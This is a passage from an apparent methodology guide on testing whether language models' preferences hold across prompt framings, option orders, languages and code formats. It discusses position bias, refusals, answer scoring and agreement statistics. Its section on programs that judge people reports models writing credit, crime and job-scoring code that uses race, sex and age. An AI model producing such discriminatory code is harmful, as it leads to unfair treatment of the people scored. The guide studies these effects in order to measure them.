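Mathematics problems usually take several steps, and a strict format may prevent a model from writing them out, though Verma did not test this explanation. A choice between two holidays needs no calculation, so enforcement may matter less there. But the census result is an average over 36 models, so an individual model could still react like Llama. Parikh also warns that "enforcement" means different things at different companies, some of which don't control the tokens directly.

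In Verma's first attempt, Qwen3-8B appeared to solve only 27% of the problems in free text, far below its usual score of about 92%. Its reasoning mode was on, and the software had cut off its replies at the length limit before they reached an answer. A mistake like this would be harder to spot in a preference test, because nobody knows what the score should be, so the evaluator should count the replies that hit the limit in each frame.

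A valid reply is also not necessarily meaningful. When Verma tested models on writing requests to tools, the share of Qwen3-8B's requests that a program could read rose by 15.5 percentage points with enforcement, but the share that were correct rose by only 5.5.

### Recommended and actually used programming tools

A developer can ask a model which programming language suits a project, or ask for the code and see which language the model uses. In *LLMs Love Python*, Twist, Syme and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in eight models, all from 2024 or earlier. They chose five projects for which they considered Python a poor fit, such as a trading platform that has to respond very quickly. Each model wrote the initial code for each project 100 times and separately ranked the best languages for it.

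In 83% of the 40 combinations of model and project, the model's most used language was not the one it recommended first. Python was the most used language in 58% of them. GPT-4o mini ranked Python fifth for the trading platform but used it in every program. The published version of the study, *A Study of LLMs’ Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), repeats the 58% figure and adds that no model ever used Rust, a language designed for speed.

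The models were more consistent about libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that programs can import. For a database project, all eight recommended SQLAlchemy first and used it in at least 99% of their programs. Twist and colleagues still call the consistency for libraries low, because few of the correlations between recommended and actual rankings were significant. Those correlations are a weak test when a program needs only one or two libraries. None of the eight models' correlations was significant for the database project, even though the first choice matched every time.

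The contradiction over languages is clearer, but the two prompts aren't quite equivalent, since one is for the best languages and the other is for initial code. A developer might sensibly write a first version in Python and the final one in something faster. GPT-4o mini could use the language it recommended once the prompt raised the issue. When Twist and colleagues told it to think about which language to use and why, its first recommendation became its most used language in four of the five projects. For the trading platform, Python's share fell from 100% to 5%.

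The results on standard programming exercises also support the typical-program reading. The models used Python for 90% to 97% of these problems overall. The exception was a set built from comments in Java programs, where the two Claude models used Java more often than Python. The prompts were in plain English and didn't name a language, but the descriptions probably resembled the text that surrounds Java code.

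### Programs that judge people

In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) show how much the answer can depend on the kind of program. They had ten models write code for seven predictions, including whether someone is creditworthy. The prompt listed attributes the program could use. Some were relevant, such as savings; some were sensitive, such as race, sex and age; and a few were irrelevant, such as favourite colour.

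One version of the prompt asked for conditional statements, which are rules such as "if savings are above this amount, add a point". The other asked for a machine-learning pipeline, a program that derives a rule from past records. Sensitive attributes appeared in 58.7% of the conditional statements and 88.3% of the pipelines.

The gap between pipelines and conditional statements also depends on how many attributes are available. In a crime prediction task with five non-sensitive attributes, Llama 3.3 70B used sensitive ones in 90% of its conditional statements and 95% of its pipelines. With 90 non-sensitive attributes, the figures were 20% and 93%. Writing a separate rule for each of 90 attributes is tedious, so a programmer picks a few, whereas a pipeline can take in all 90 columns at once. The model seems to have followed the usual practice for each type of program, so the pipelines don't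 necessarily reveal a hidden prejudice.

Llama used 89.1% of the sensitive attributes in its pipelines but only 11.0% of the irrelevant ones, and Bui and colleagues call including the sensitive ones a deliberate choice. A simpler explanation is that the models kept attributes that might improve the prediction, such as age, and left out those that presumably couldn't, such as favourite colour. Using sensitive attributes for this reason can still lead to discrimination. Models recognised the use of sensitive attributes in existing code about equally well for both types of program, so ignorance doesn't explain the gap between the two types.

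Two programs in this study with the same purpose and the same available attributes produced figures 30 points apart, which shows that "code" is too broad a category to count as one frame. The study does not show how code differs from conversation, because both conditions are code.

No published study appears to give models the same preference or moral dilemma both in conversation and as code to complete. The closest is *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study gave nine models an example of a function that treats groups equally, then had them complete a partly written function that scores people for a job, a university place or medical treatment, using inputs that included gender and race. It counted a completed function as biased if it gave different scores to different groups.

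On average, 64% of the functions were biased when models wrote the code immediately and 40% when they reasoned first. The code's average quality score also fell, from 0.72 to 0.59. The drop in bias fits both readings, since reasoning could either improve on a careless completion or restore the caution of a chat reply.

A biased function is also weak evidence of a preference. A programmer given `gender` as an input will usually assume that the function should use it, and a model's code may reflect the same assumption. Sun and colleagues did not ask the models in conversation whether a hospital should favour one group of patients, so the study can't show whether the models' choices in code contradict what they would say when asked directly. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

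### Making a code frame easier to interpret

The safest code frame for the holiday item is the plain question with a request for a JSON reply. The model still makes the choice, and any difference from the strict frame comes from the reply format. The evaluator can add a second version with a reason field before the answer. Enforcement should be off at first to show how often the model declines to choose.

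The function with a missing return value needs more preparation. To check whose preference the model returns, the evaluator can write two versions of the function. A comment in the first describes the return value as the model's own preference, and a comment in the second describes it as the default for visitors to a travel website. This check works best on items where the two answers are likely to differ.

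Suppose a model picks the mountains 80% of the time in the strict frame and 78% in the function that asks for its own preference, but only 25% in the function for a travel website. The model evidently distinguishes between the two purposes, and its conversational answer carries over into code. If it picks the mountains 30% of the time in the function without any comment, it is probably choosing a default for users there. If it picks them about 25% of the time in all three functions, the comment about its own preference had no effect, and the code frame may measure only what such programs usually contain.

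The five versions of this frame should also have different function names, field names and comments, because a function called `get_default()` suggests a conventional answer more strongly than one called `my_choice()`.

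## Option order, answer words and refusals

All five holiday frames mention the sea first, so a model that always picks the first option would give the same answer to all five. Before comparing frames, the evaluator has to present each one in both orders and decide how to count replies that choose neither option.

### Content and position scores

Let a₁ be the share of answers that choose option A when A comes first, and a₂ the share that choose A when it comes second. Two scores separate a lean towards A from a lean towards a place in the list:

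content score = (a₁ + a₂)/2

position score = (a₁ − a₂)/2

The content score is 1 if the model always chooses A, 0 if it always chooses B, and 0.5 if it leans neither way overall. The position score is 0.5 if the model always takes the first option, −0.5 if it always takes the second, and 0 if order makes no difference. Here are four invented cases, with the sea as option A:

| Model's behaviour | a₁ | a₂ | Content score | Position score |
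|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first option | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Is indifferent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Leans towards the sea and the first option | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Leans towards the sea only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The model that always takes the first option and the indifferent one have the same content score and differ only in their position score. Swapping the order also prevents false disagreements between frames. Suppose that in the strict frame a model chooses the sea 90% of the time when it is listed first and 50% when it is listed second, while in the French frame it chooses the sea 70% of the time in either position. An evaluator who always put the sea first would report a drop from 90% to 70%, but the content score is 0.70 in both frames.

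With n answers in each order, both scores have a standard error of ½√(a₁(1 − a₁)/n + a₂(1 − a₂)/n). For an indifferent model with 50 answers in each order, the standard error is 0.05.

The swap has to be made everywhere the options are listed. The strict frame lists them twice, in the question and in the answer instruction. In a code frame, the comment that gives the allowed values also has to change.

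If the options carry labels such as A and B, swapping them also changes each option's letter, and the model may favour a letter rather than a place in the list. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) tested the two causes separately. Shuffling the letters, so that B could mark any place, hardly changed the bias. Removing the letters, so that models answered with an option's text, reduced it notably. Letters therefore seem to have caused much of the bias in those early models, although some position bias remained and varied irregularly between models and tasks. The holiday frames avoid letter bias by asking for words.

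The direction of position bias is hard to predict. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases* (2025), which ran more than 167,000 simulated survey interviews, all nine models favoured the last option. In *Fragile Preferences* (2025), models comparing CVs and choosing colours favoured the first option when all the options were good, but later ones when the quality was lower. Commands may also push models towards the first option, as results from Blumer and colleagues' prompts suggested. An evaluator therefore has to swap the order of the options for every item in every frame, rather than measure position bias once and subtract it everywhere.

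Option order needs the most care when a model values the two options almost equally, as may well be the case for a holiday by the sea and one in the mountains. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position bias was concentrated in such choices.

### Models that lock onto one answer

Won, Jang and Kim (2026) show in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that swapping the order of the options but reporting only the average can hide bias. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean between values such as candour and care, or consistency and mercy, and required a single letter as the answer. Each model answered each dilemma 20 times in each order.

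A dilemma is position-locked if the model's majority letter stays the same when the options swap places. This happens when the position score is further from 0 than the content score is from 0.5. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, which gives a content score of exactly 0.50. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the order changed and chose the same side 93% of the time.

DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Opus 4.8 on 11, Claude Sonnet 5 on nine and GPT-5.5 on none. Won and colleagues also calculated an index of how strongly each model commits, which is twice the average distance of the content score from 0.5 and runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.06 for DeepSeek, 0.34 for Opus, 0.48 for Sonnet and 0.95 for GPT-5.5. Opus's index was 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where its letter followed the options, so its overall index could be misread as a sign of mild values.

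The index and the share of locked dilemmas have a correlation of −0.986 across the nine models. As Won and colleagues acknowledge, a locked dilemma has a content score near 0.5 almost by definition, so the correlation is not independent evidence.

An indifferent model can also look locked by chance. With 20 answers in each order, each letter has a 0.412 probability of getting a majority, and the probability of a tie is 0.176. The same letter will therefore get the majority in both orders with probability 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, or in about six dilemmas out of 18. Sonnet's nine could be due to chance, but the counts for Opus and DeepSeek are too high for that. The position score is more informative than a count of majorities because it measures the size of the bias. With 20 answers in each order, an indifferent model will rarely score beyond 0.16 in either direction by chance, whereas a completely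 locked model scores 0.5.

The results also depended on how the researchers reached the model. The first answers from the Claude models came through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, which adds its own system prompt. Won and colleagues then sent the dilemmas directly to Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other programs use the model, first without reasoning and then with it:

| Claude Opus 4.8 | Locked dilemmas | Commitment index |
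|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11 of 18 | 0.34 |
| API, reasoning off | 7 of 18 | 0.66 |
| API, reasoning on | 4 of 18 | 0.64 |

Seven locked dilemmas is close to what chance alone would produce in an indifferent model. Most of the rise in the index came from changing the program, with reasoning off in both cases. DeepSeek changed even more when the researchers used its own API and let it reason. Its locked dilemmas fell from 18 to four, and its index rose from 0.06 to 0.63.

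The lock does not account for all of the change. Opus switched sides on four dilemmas between Claude Code and the API. GPT-5.5 switched on none between its first client and the API, but on three when the researchers used another agent program. Adding a generic agent-style system prompt to the API calls shifted Opus's shares by an average of 0.17 and Sonnet's by 0.13, although sampling error alone could account for up to 0.09. If an evaluator runs the chat frames through an API and the code frame inside a coding program, differences in the results may therefore not be due to the frame alone.

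When Won and colleagues translated the dilemmas into English, each model's answers also shifted, by an average of 0.15 to 0.26, and each model switched sides on two to six dilemmas. Differences in how often the models reasoned may explain some of this. At the same reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 reasoned on 21% of the Korean prompts and 78% of the English ones. The amount of reasoning may also differ between the French and Chinese frames at the same setting, so the evaluator should record whether the model reasoned before each answer.

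However, a lack of reasoning doesn't always cause a lock. The newer Claude Opus 5, answering in English, was locked on at most one dilemma at each effort level, including the two lowest, where it never reasoned.

Won and colleagues also tried eight questions of taste, such as which name suits a café. These are closer to the holiday question than the dilemmas are. Opus 4.8 had an index of 0.03, compared with 0.53 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Won and colleagues did not measure position lock on these questions, so Opus may have been indifferent or repeating a letter.

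Replacing the forced choice with a rating scale doesn't guarantee coherent answers either. In *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, Nikolaev (2026) asked models about disputed issues such as nuclear power and the legal status of sex work. The five-point scale ran from support for one position to support for the other, with indifference in the middle. Models rarely declared themselves neutral, and their answers were often incoherent. When they did take a stance, they agreed with one another to a remarkable degree. A single answer on one side of the midpoint is therefore not enough to establish a preference.

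### Yes-or-no questions

Some evaluators ask about one option at a time, as in "Do you approve of this?" A "yes" could reflect the model's judgement, a habit of saying "yes", or "yes" coming first in the instructions. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these causes using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million answers from ten models, most of which were run under several reasoning settings.

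The test pairs opposite questions, so a model that answers "yes" to "do you approve?" should answer "no" to "do you oppose?" Let d be the share of answers that endorse the action under the "approve" question minus the share that endorse it under the "oppose" question. A consistent model has d = 0. A model that always answers "no" has d = −1, because it rejects the action under the "approve" question and endorses it under the "oppose" question.

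Huang measured d with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first, and split the result in two:

position effect = ½(d_yes-first − d_no-first)

word effect = ½(d_yes-first + d_no-first)

The word effect and the position effect add up to d_yes-first, the value of d when "yes" is printed first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, this was −0.91, so the model said "no" to nearly everything. The word effect was −0.70, a bias towards the word "no", and the position effect was −0.21, a bias towards the word printed last. With "no" printed first, d must have been −0.49. These values come from fewer complete sets of answers than Huang had planned. The position effect's scale is twice as wide as the position score's, so −0.21 corresponds to a position score of about −0.10.

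Even this test can miss a bias towards affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B to detect it. The prompts independently varied which label meant the affirmative answer, which answer came first, and whether the question was about approving or opposing. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had looked almost unbiased in the yes-or-no version, with d = −0.08. With neutral labels, it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, the largest in the study. A bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled this out in the yes-or-no version.

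Reasoning helped some models more than others. In Sonnet 4.5, it moved d 0.70 closer to zero. In Luna, the pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22, but d did not reflect this improvement, staying between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three effort levels.

The question "Sea or mountains?" avoids these problems because neither answer means yes or no. But a prompt written as code can reintroduce them if it asks the model to set a field such as `prefers_sea` to true or false. The evaluator then needs a matching `prefers_mountains` field in a separate prompt, and should list "true" and "false" in both orders.

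Huang's results also show that the content score can understate a model's preference. The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided and disappeared where it strongly favored one option. Huang describes this pattern with a logistic curve, in which a bias multiplies or divides the odds of an answer by a fixed amount. Suppose the odds of choosing the sea would be 9 to 1 without position bias, and that listing it first multiplies those odds by 9 and listing it second divides them by 9. Then a₁ is 0.99, a₂ is 0.50, and the content score is 0.74, although the share without position bias would be 0.90.

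Two frames can therefore have different content scores even if the underlying preference is equally strong in both. When their position scores differ widely, the evaluator should also average the log-odds of a₁ and a₂, which recovers the 0.90 in this example. The calculation doesn't work if either share is exactly 0 or 1.

### Hedges and refusals

Suppose an evaluator collects 20 replies to the casual holiday question. In twelve, the model says something like "depends what you're in the mood for", in seven it chooses the sea, and in one it chooses the mountains. The sea gets seven of the eight choices (87.5%) but only seven of the 20 replies (35%).

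Now suppose that under the strict frame, which forces an answer, the model chooses the sea 13 times out of 20, or 65%. If the evaluator drops the hedged replies, the casual frame seems to strengthen the preference for the sea from 65% to 87.5%. But if the 12 hedged replies would have split evenly under a forced choice, the sea would have 13 out of 20 in the casual frame too. Depending on the split, its share could be anywhere from 35% to 95%.

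Hedges and refusals are missing answers, and the evaluator should count them separately for each frame and each option order. Counting them as votes against the sea would make the model look keener on the mountains, while splitting them evenly between the two would assume that the model is indifferent. It is simplest to report all the counts (seven sea, one mountains, 12 neither) alongside the share among definite choices.

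Refusals depend on the setup as well as the question. In Won and colleagues' study, Opus 4.8 refused 74 of 720 times through the API but never through Claude Code. It usually refused on the grounds that a single letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation, or that the decision was not its to make. In a separate API run, it refused 85 times without the agent-style system prompt and never with it.

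In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models may decline to choose. They asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways. In direct comparisons, the model said which of two values matters more. In 3,000 dilemmas, it chose between actions that served different values. They correlated the two rankings, first with forced choices and then with "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as extra answers.

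When the direct comparisons allowed the extra answers, models used them at least 48.2% of the time, and at least one model used them every time. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when only the direct comparisons allowed the extra answers. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to weak preferences dropping out of the ranking while strong ones remained. When the dilemmas allowed the extra answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

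The rankings use only definite choices, and few may have remained, so that final drop doesn't show that the models' values contradict each other. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. A model that declines to choose on 90% of them leaves 12 comparisons, but connecting 16 values in a single ranking takes at least 15. The study does show that allowing neutral answers in only one of two tests can greatly change how well their results agree. The strict and casual holiday frames differ in this way.

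Models sometimes pick a listed option even when they should reject them all. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models selection problems with "none of the above" as an answer. When a listed option was correct, no model chose "none of the above". When no listed option was correct, three of the models chose it 56% to 61% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 3% of the time. These problems have right answers, unlike the holiday question. Still, a low rate of "no preference" answers is weak evidence that a model has a preference, since some models tend to pick from the listed options regardless.

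The same study compared free-form replies with multiple choice on questions where the information given did not determine a preference. The format significantly changed the answers in 39 of 79 combinations of model and task.

When a model has no preference, its choice may depend on an irrelevant feature of the prompt. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, asked models to choose on behalf of described users. In one item, the choice was between a tangerine phone case and a pewter one. The researchers described the user as having no consistent leaning in colour saturation and changed only whether the user liked risk. In the main test, with five open models, this kind of change shifted choices noticeably in 38% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. When asked, the models correctly reported that the user had no preference.

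Ren and colleagues also point out that having no preference does not require choosing each option equally often. Someone who doesn't care about colour may always take the case nearest the front of the drawer. If a model answers "no preference" in the casual frame and picks the sea 90% of the time in the strict one, both results can be correct.

The evaluator should therefore run each frame in two versions, one that forces a choice and one that explicitly allows "no preference", and compare each version across frames. If the model rarely chooses "no preference" in any frame but often hedges in the casual one, the hedging may be a response to the tone of the question.

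### Extracting the answer

A person or program has to classify each reply as "sea", "mountains" or neither, and classification mistakes can look like framing effects. For example, a program that searches for the word "sea" would count "I'd skip the sea" as a choice of the sea. A casual frame produces many more such replies than a strict one, so the program would make more mistakes in the casual frame.

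Won and colleagues found an error of this kind in their own study. Their program accepted any A or B anywhere in a reply, so it recorded a letter even when Haiku answered "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B", as it sometimes did. On one dilemma, 26 of Haiku's 40 replies were refusals or hedges, and the letters wrongly recorded for them made the dilemma look position-locked. When the researchers counted a choice only if the reply began with A or B, the dilemma no longer looked position-locked. They could correct the mistake because they had saved the full replies.

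Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring errors explain much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates for each set, and scored the answers in two ways. The first method applied fixed rules. For multiple-choice questions, it took the option with the highest probability, regardless of what the model would have written. For some open questions, it compared the reply's text with the correct answer. The second method used another language model to judge whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

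On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates when a fixed rule scored the answers, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge model scored them, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also became more stable, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the fixed rule could recognise equivalent expressions, both methods gave stable results. The instability therefore comes from rigid rules, and a well-designed rule can work as well as a judge.

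Wording still had some effect. When people scored a sample of the replies, 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, only 52% did. Average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change, if the gains and losses cancel out. Hua and colleagues give evaluators good reason to check their scoring first, but their questions have right answers, so the results don't show that preferences are stable.

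Given these findings, an evaluator who reads the probabilities of "sea" and "mountains" directly should also report their combined probability for each frame. If that total is low, rescaling the two probabilities to sum to one can turn a likely hedge into a choice, just as enforcing a format can.

A judge model can work very well for free replies. Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words, without labels or a yes-or-no format, and two judge models from different families recorded which course the model chose in each reply. Both judges found a definite decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and disagreed only about whether a reply contained a decision. The decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' separate ratings of the two courses.

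Huang's prompts asked for a decision, so replies to casual holiday questions will probably include more hedges and borderline cases. "Honestly both, but I'd lean sea" could count as a choice or as a hedge. The evaluator should write a rule for such cases before scoring and apply it to every frame.

Empty replies, error messages and replies that break the required format need their own category, because they may only mean that the software failed or, as in the JSON census, that a model can't write the format. The judge also needs a "no choice" category. A person should check a sample of replies from every frame, with extra replies that are hard to classify as a hedge or a choice. Showing the judge both options in a random order makes its own position bias less likely to affect the results.

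## Calculating agreement between the versions

Suppose an evaluator asks a model the sea-or-mountains question 40 times in each of the five frames, 20 times in each option order, and every reply makes a clear choice. The results are invented:

| Frame | Answers for the sea | Share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34 of 40 | 85% | 5.6 points |
| Casual | 32 of 40 | 80% | 6.3 points |
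| French | 30 of 40 | 75% | 6.8 points |
| Chinese | 16 of 40 | 40% | 7.7 points |
| Code | 6 of 40 | 15% | 5.6 points |

The pooled share of answers for the sea depends on which frames the evaluator included. Across all 200 answers it is 59% (118 answers), which would suggest a mild preference for the sea, although no single frame came within 15 points of that figure. If a second code frame with the same result as the first replaced the casual one, the pooled share would be 46%, and the model would seem to lean towards the mountains.

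Comparing majority answers keeps more of the pattern. The majority answer is the sea in the strict, casual and French frames, and the mountains in the Chinese and code frames. These answers match in four of the ten pairs of frames. Four is the lowest possible score with five frames and two options, because the most even split is three to two. A model that chose at random would match in five pairs on average.

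### Which gaps are larger than chance

For two frames with shares p₁ and p₂, each from n answers, the standard error of the gap is

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n).

This slightly overstates the error if the answers depend on option order, since each frame uses both orders equally. Four of the ten pairs show the range:

| Frames compared | Gap | Standard error | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
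| Strict and French | 10 points | 8.9 points | 1.1 |
| Chinese and code | 25 points | 9.6 points | 2.6 |
| French and Chinese | 35 points | 10.3 points | 3.4 |
| Strict and code | 70 points | 8.0 points | 8.8 |

If two frames had the same true share, the last figure would exceed 2 in about 5% of tests. Testing ten pairs gives ten chances of a false alarm, so a cautious evaluator would divide the 5% by ten, which raises the threshold to about 2.8. The strict and French frames can't be distinguished at either threshold, while the strict and code frames clearly differ. The Chinese and code frames have the same majority answer but still differ at the lower threshold, though not at the higher one.

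The strict and French frames may differ even though these results don't distinguish them. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −7 to 27 points. The evaluator would need about 250 answers per frame to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true rates were 85% and 75%.

The count of matching pairs is uncertain too. A model with no preference would split its answers at least as unevenly as the 16 to 24 seen in Chinese about 27% of the time. If the true majority in Chinese were for the sea, six pairs would match instead of four.

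These standard errors also apply only to the exact wordings used. If each frame had a single wording, and shares varied between paraphrases with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the gap between French and Chinese would rise to about 17.5 points. That gap would then be only twice its standard error, while the gap between strict and code would still be more than four times its own.

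### Repeating the same frame

A model that picks the sea 85% of the time will not always match its own previous answer. Two independent answers to the strict question match with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| Answers compared | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| Strict and strict | 74.5% |
| French and French | 62.5% |
| Strict and French | 67.5% |
| Strict and code | 25.5% |

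Strict and French answers match 67.5% of the time. This should be compared with the average of the two same-frame figures, 68.5%, which is only one percentage point higher. Reporting the 67.5% alone would make the two frames sound far less consistent than they are. A French answer is more likely to match a strict answer than another French one.

In general, the shortfall equals (p₁ − p₂)². A gap of 10 points between two shares lowers the match rate by 1 point, and a gap of 70 points lowers it by 49. Match rates between single answers are therefore a poor way to detect small effects, and comparing the shares works better.

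Every test needs a noise baseline from a repeat run of the same frame, with the same wording, settings and number of answers. Without one, ordinary variation can be mistaken for an effect of language, as it could have been in Ong and Vikati's comparison of software recommendations. Parikh's repeat sampling in the JSON census also provided a noise baseline.

Each version needs the same number of answers because a majority becomes more stable as answers accumulate. If the true share for the sea is 0.70, the sea will be the majority answer in 78% of sets of three answers and 90% of sets of nine. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) handles this well. The study ran its base prompt ten times for each simulated respondent but each prompt variant only three times, so it compared prompts using three separate runs of the base prompt instead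 of the original ten.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

With many items, the simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two frames have the same majority answer. Some of those matches would occur even if the frames had nothing in common. Cohen's kappa subtracts them:

κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the two frames pick option A on shares q₁ and q₂ of the items, then P_e = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). Like Fleiss' kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

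The same observed agreement can produce very different kappas. Here are two invented sets of 100 items:

| | Balanced answers | Skewed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both frames pick A | 40 | 80 |
| Only the first frame picks A | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second frame picks A | 10 | 10 |
| Both frames pick B | 40 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

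In the skewed set, the model picks B on ten items under each frame, but never on the same ten. All the agreement comes from the model's general lean towards A.

Statisticians often treat such low values as a flaw in kappa. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three people classified 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities. Nearly all the trials randomised individuals, and observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was only 0.04. Zec and colleagues recommend Gwet's AC1 instead, which came to 0.88. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but for two options it sets expected agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of A.

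AC1 is 0.60 for the balanced set above and 0.76 for the skewed one. It is a reasonable summary of how often the frames give the same answer, but it would mislead an evaluator who wants to know whether they produce the same exceptions, because in the skewed set they share none. Readers can answer both questions from the four counts, which take up little room in a report.

Kappa also depends on which option in each pair is labelled A. For pairs such as sea or mountains and tea or coffee, that choice is arbitrary. If the evaluator swapped the labels on a random half of the skewed items, each frame would pick A about half the time, and kappa would rise to about 0.60 without any answer changing. Setting expected agreement at one half makes more sense for such items and gives κ = 2P_o − 1. The usual formula suits categories that mean the same thing in every item, such as "yes" and "no".

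Two models can have the same raw agreement but differ once it is corrected for chance. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no votes in Switzerland's four national languages (German, French, Italian and Romansh). GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four on 97.9% of the votes, Qwen and Grok each on 83.3%, and Mistral on 50.0%. Qwen answered "yes" about half the time in every language, while Grok did so 6% to 17% of the time, depending on the language. At these rates, if the answers in different languages were unrelated, Qwen would still agree across all four on about 12% of votes and Grok on about 61%. Correcting for this in the same way as kappa gives 0.81 for Qwen and 0.57 for Grok.

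The correction becomes unstable when one answer is very rare, because a few items can change kappa a lot. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) compares three prompts for extracting facts from hospital notes, and filters out fields with this problem before calculating a median kappa.

### Several frames, rankings and distributions

Kappa in this form compares two frames at a time. Krippendorff's alpha covers any number of them and tolerates missing answers. Its formula is

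α = 1 − D_o/D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement within items and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, so that "agree" counts as closer to "strongly agree" than to "disagree". It suits a test of five frames in which the model sometimes refuses. But a single alpha does not show which frame disagrees with the rest, so the evaluator should publish the pairwise figures as well. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* points out that skewed answers can lower all measures of this family, and recommends checking how much each category contributes.

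Missing answers can distort the results even when the calculation tolerates them. In the Swiss study, Mistral refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions and voted "yes" on 82% of the rest. Counting the refusals as "no" would lower the "yes" share to about 48%.

A stricter measure counts only the items on which every frame agrees. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, wrote each of 11,842 factual questions as multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended. Before any extra training, the model GLM4-9B answered about 12% of the test questions correctly in all four formats. Because that figure also depends on how hard the questions are, Liu and colleagues divide it by the share answered correctly in at least one format. Preference items have no correct answer, so the evaluator can report the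 share of items on which every frame produces the same choice. With two options and five frames, random answers would all match on 1 item in 16.

When the evaluator has fitted a ranking to many choices, the natural measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For n options without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an option's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

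Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, compared agreement between wordings with agreement between repeat runs of the same prompt. They asked eight models which of two films they preferred, drawing pairs from a list of 200 films, and repeated this five times. Rankings from different runs of the same prompt had average correlations of 0.83 to 0.93, depending on the model. For the four larger models, they also tried "like more" and "closer to your taste" in place of "prefer". Rankings from these three wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, about as well as those from repeat runs.

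Without the baseline, the correlation of 0.86 between wordings could make the effect of wording look larger than it is, because most of the shortfall from 1 probably has nothing to do with wording. A more likely cause is that each run compared a different selection of pairs. Random answers don't explain the shortfall, since the temperature was 0 and every model repeated its answer to the same pair at least 95% of the time. The baseline therefore has to use the same statistic as the comparison between wordings, because the consistency of single answers would have made it too high.

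A fourth prompt asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience. Its rankings correlated with those from the other three prompts at only about 0.26 to 0.31. This prompt changes who the choice is for, so it is a different item, not another frame of the same one. The three wordings that agreed differ by only a few words and share an answer format, so their agreement is little evidence of how a casual or code frame would compare.

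A rank correlation also ignores shifts that move every option equally, and so does not detect a frame that makes a model more or less decisive. For that, the evaluator can measure the distance between the two distributions of answers:

D = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|,

where p_k and q_k are the shares of option k in each frame. With two options, D is just the gap between the shares, such as 0.70 for the strict and code frames. For answers on an ordered scale, the Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far along the scale the answers have moved.

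Comparing overall distributions and comparing answers item by item can give opposite results. A model might pick A on half the items under each of two frames, but on different halves, so that the distributions match and every answer differs. The study of simulated respondents found the reverse, with some prompts matching individual people more often but reproducing the overall distribution less well. If 60% of people agree with a statement, for example, a model that answers "agree" for everyone matches 60% of them but gets the distribution badly wrong. A model that answers "agree" for a random 60% gets the distribution right but matches only 52%.

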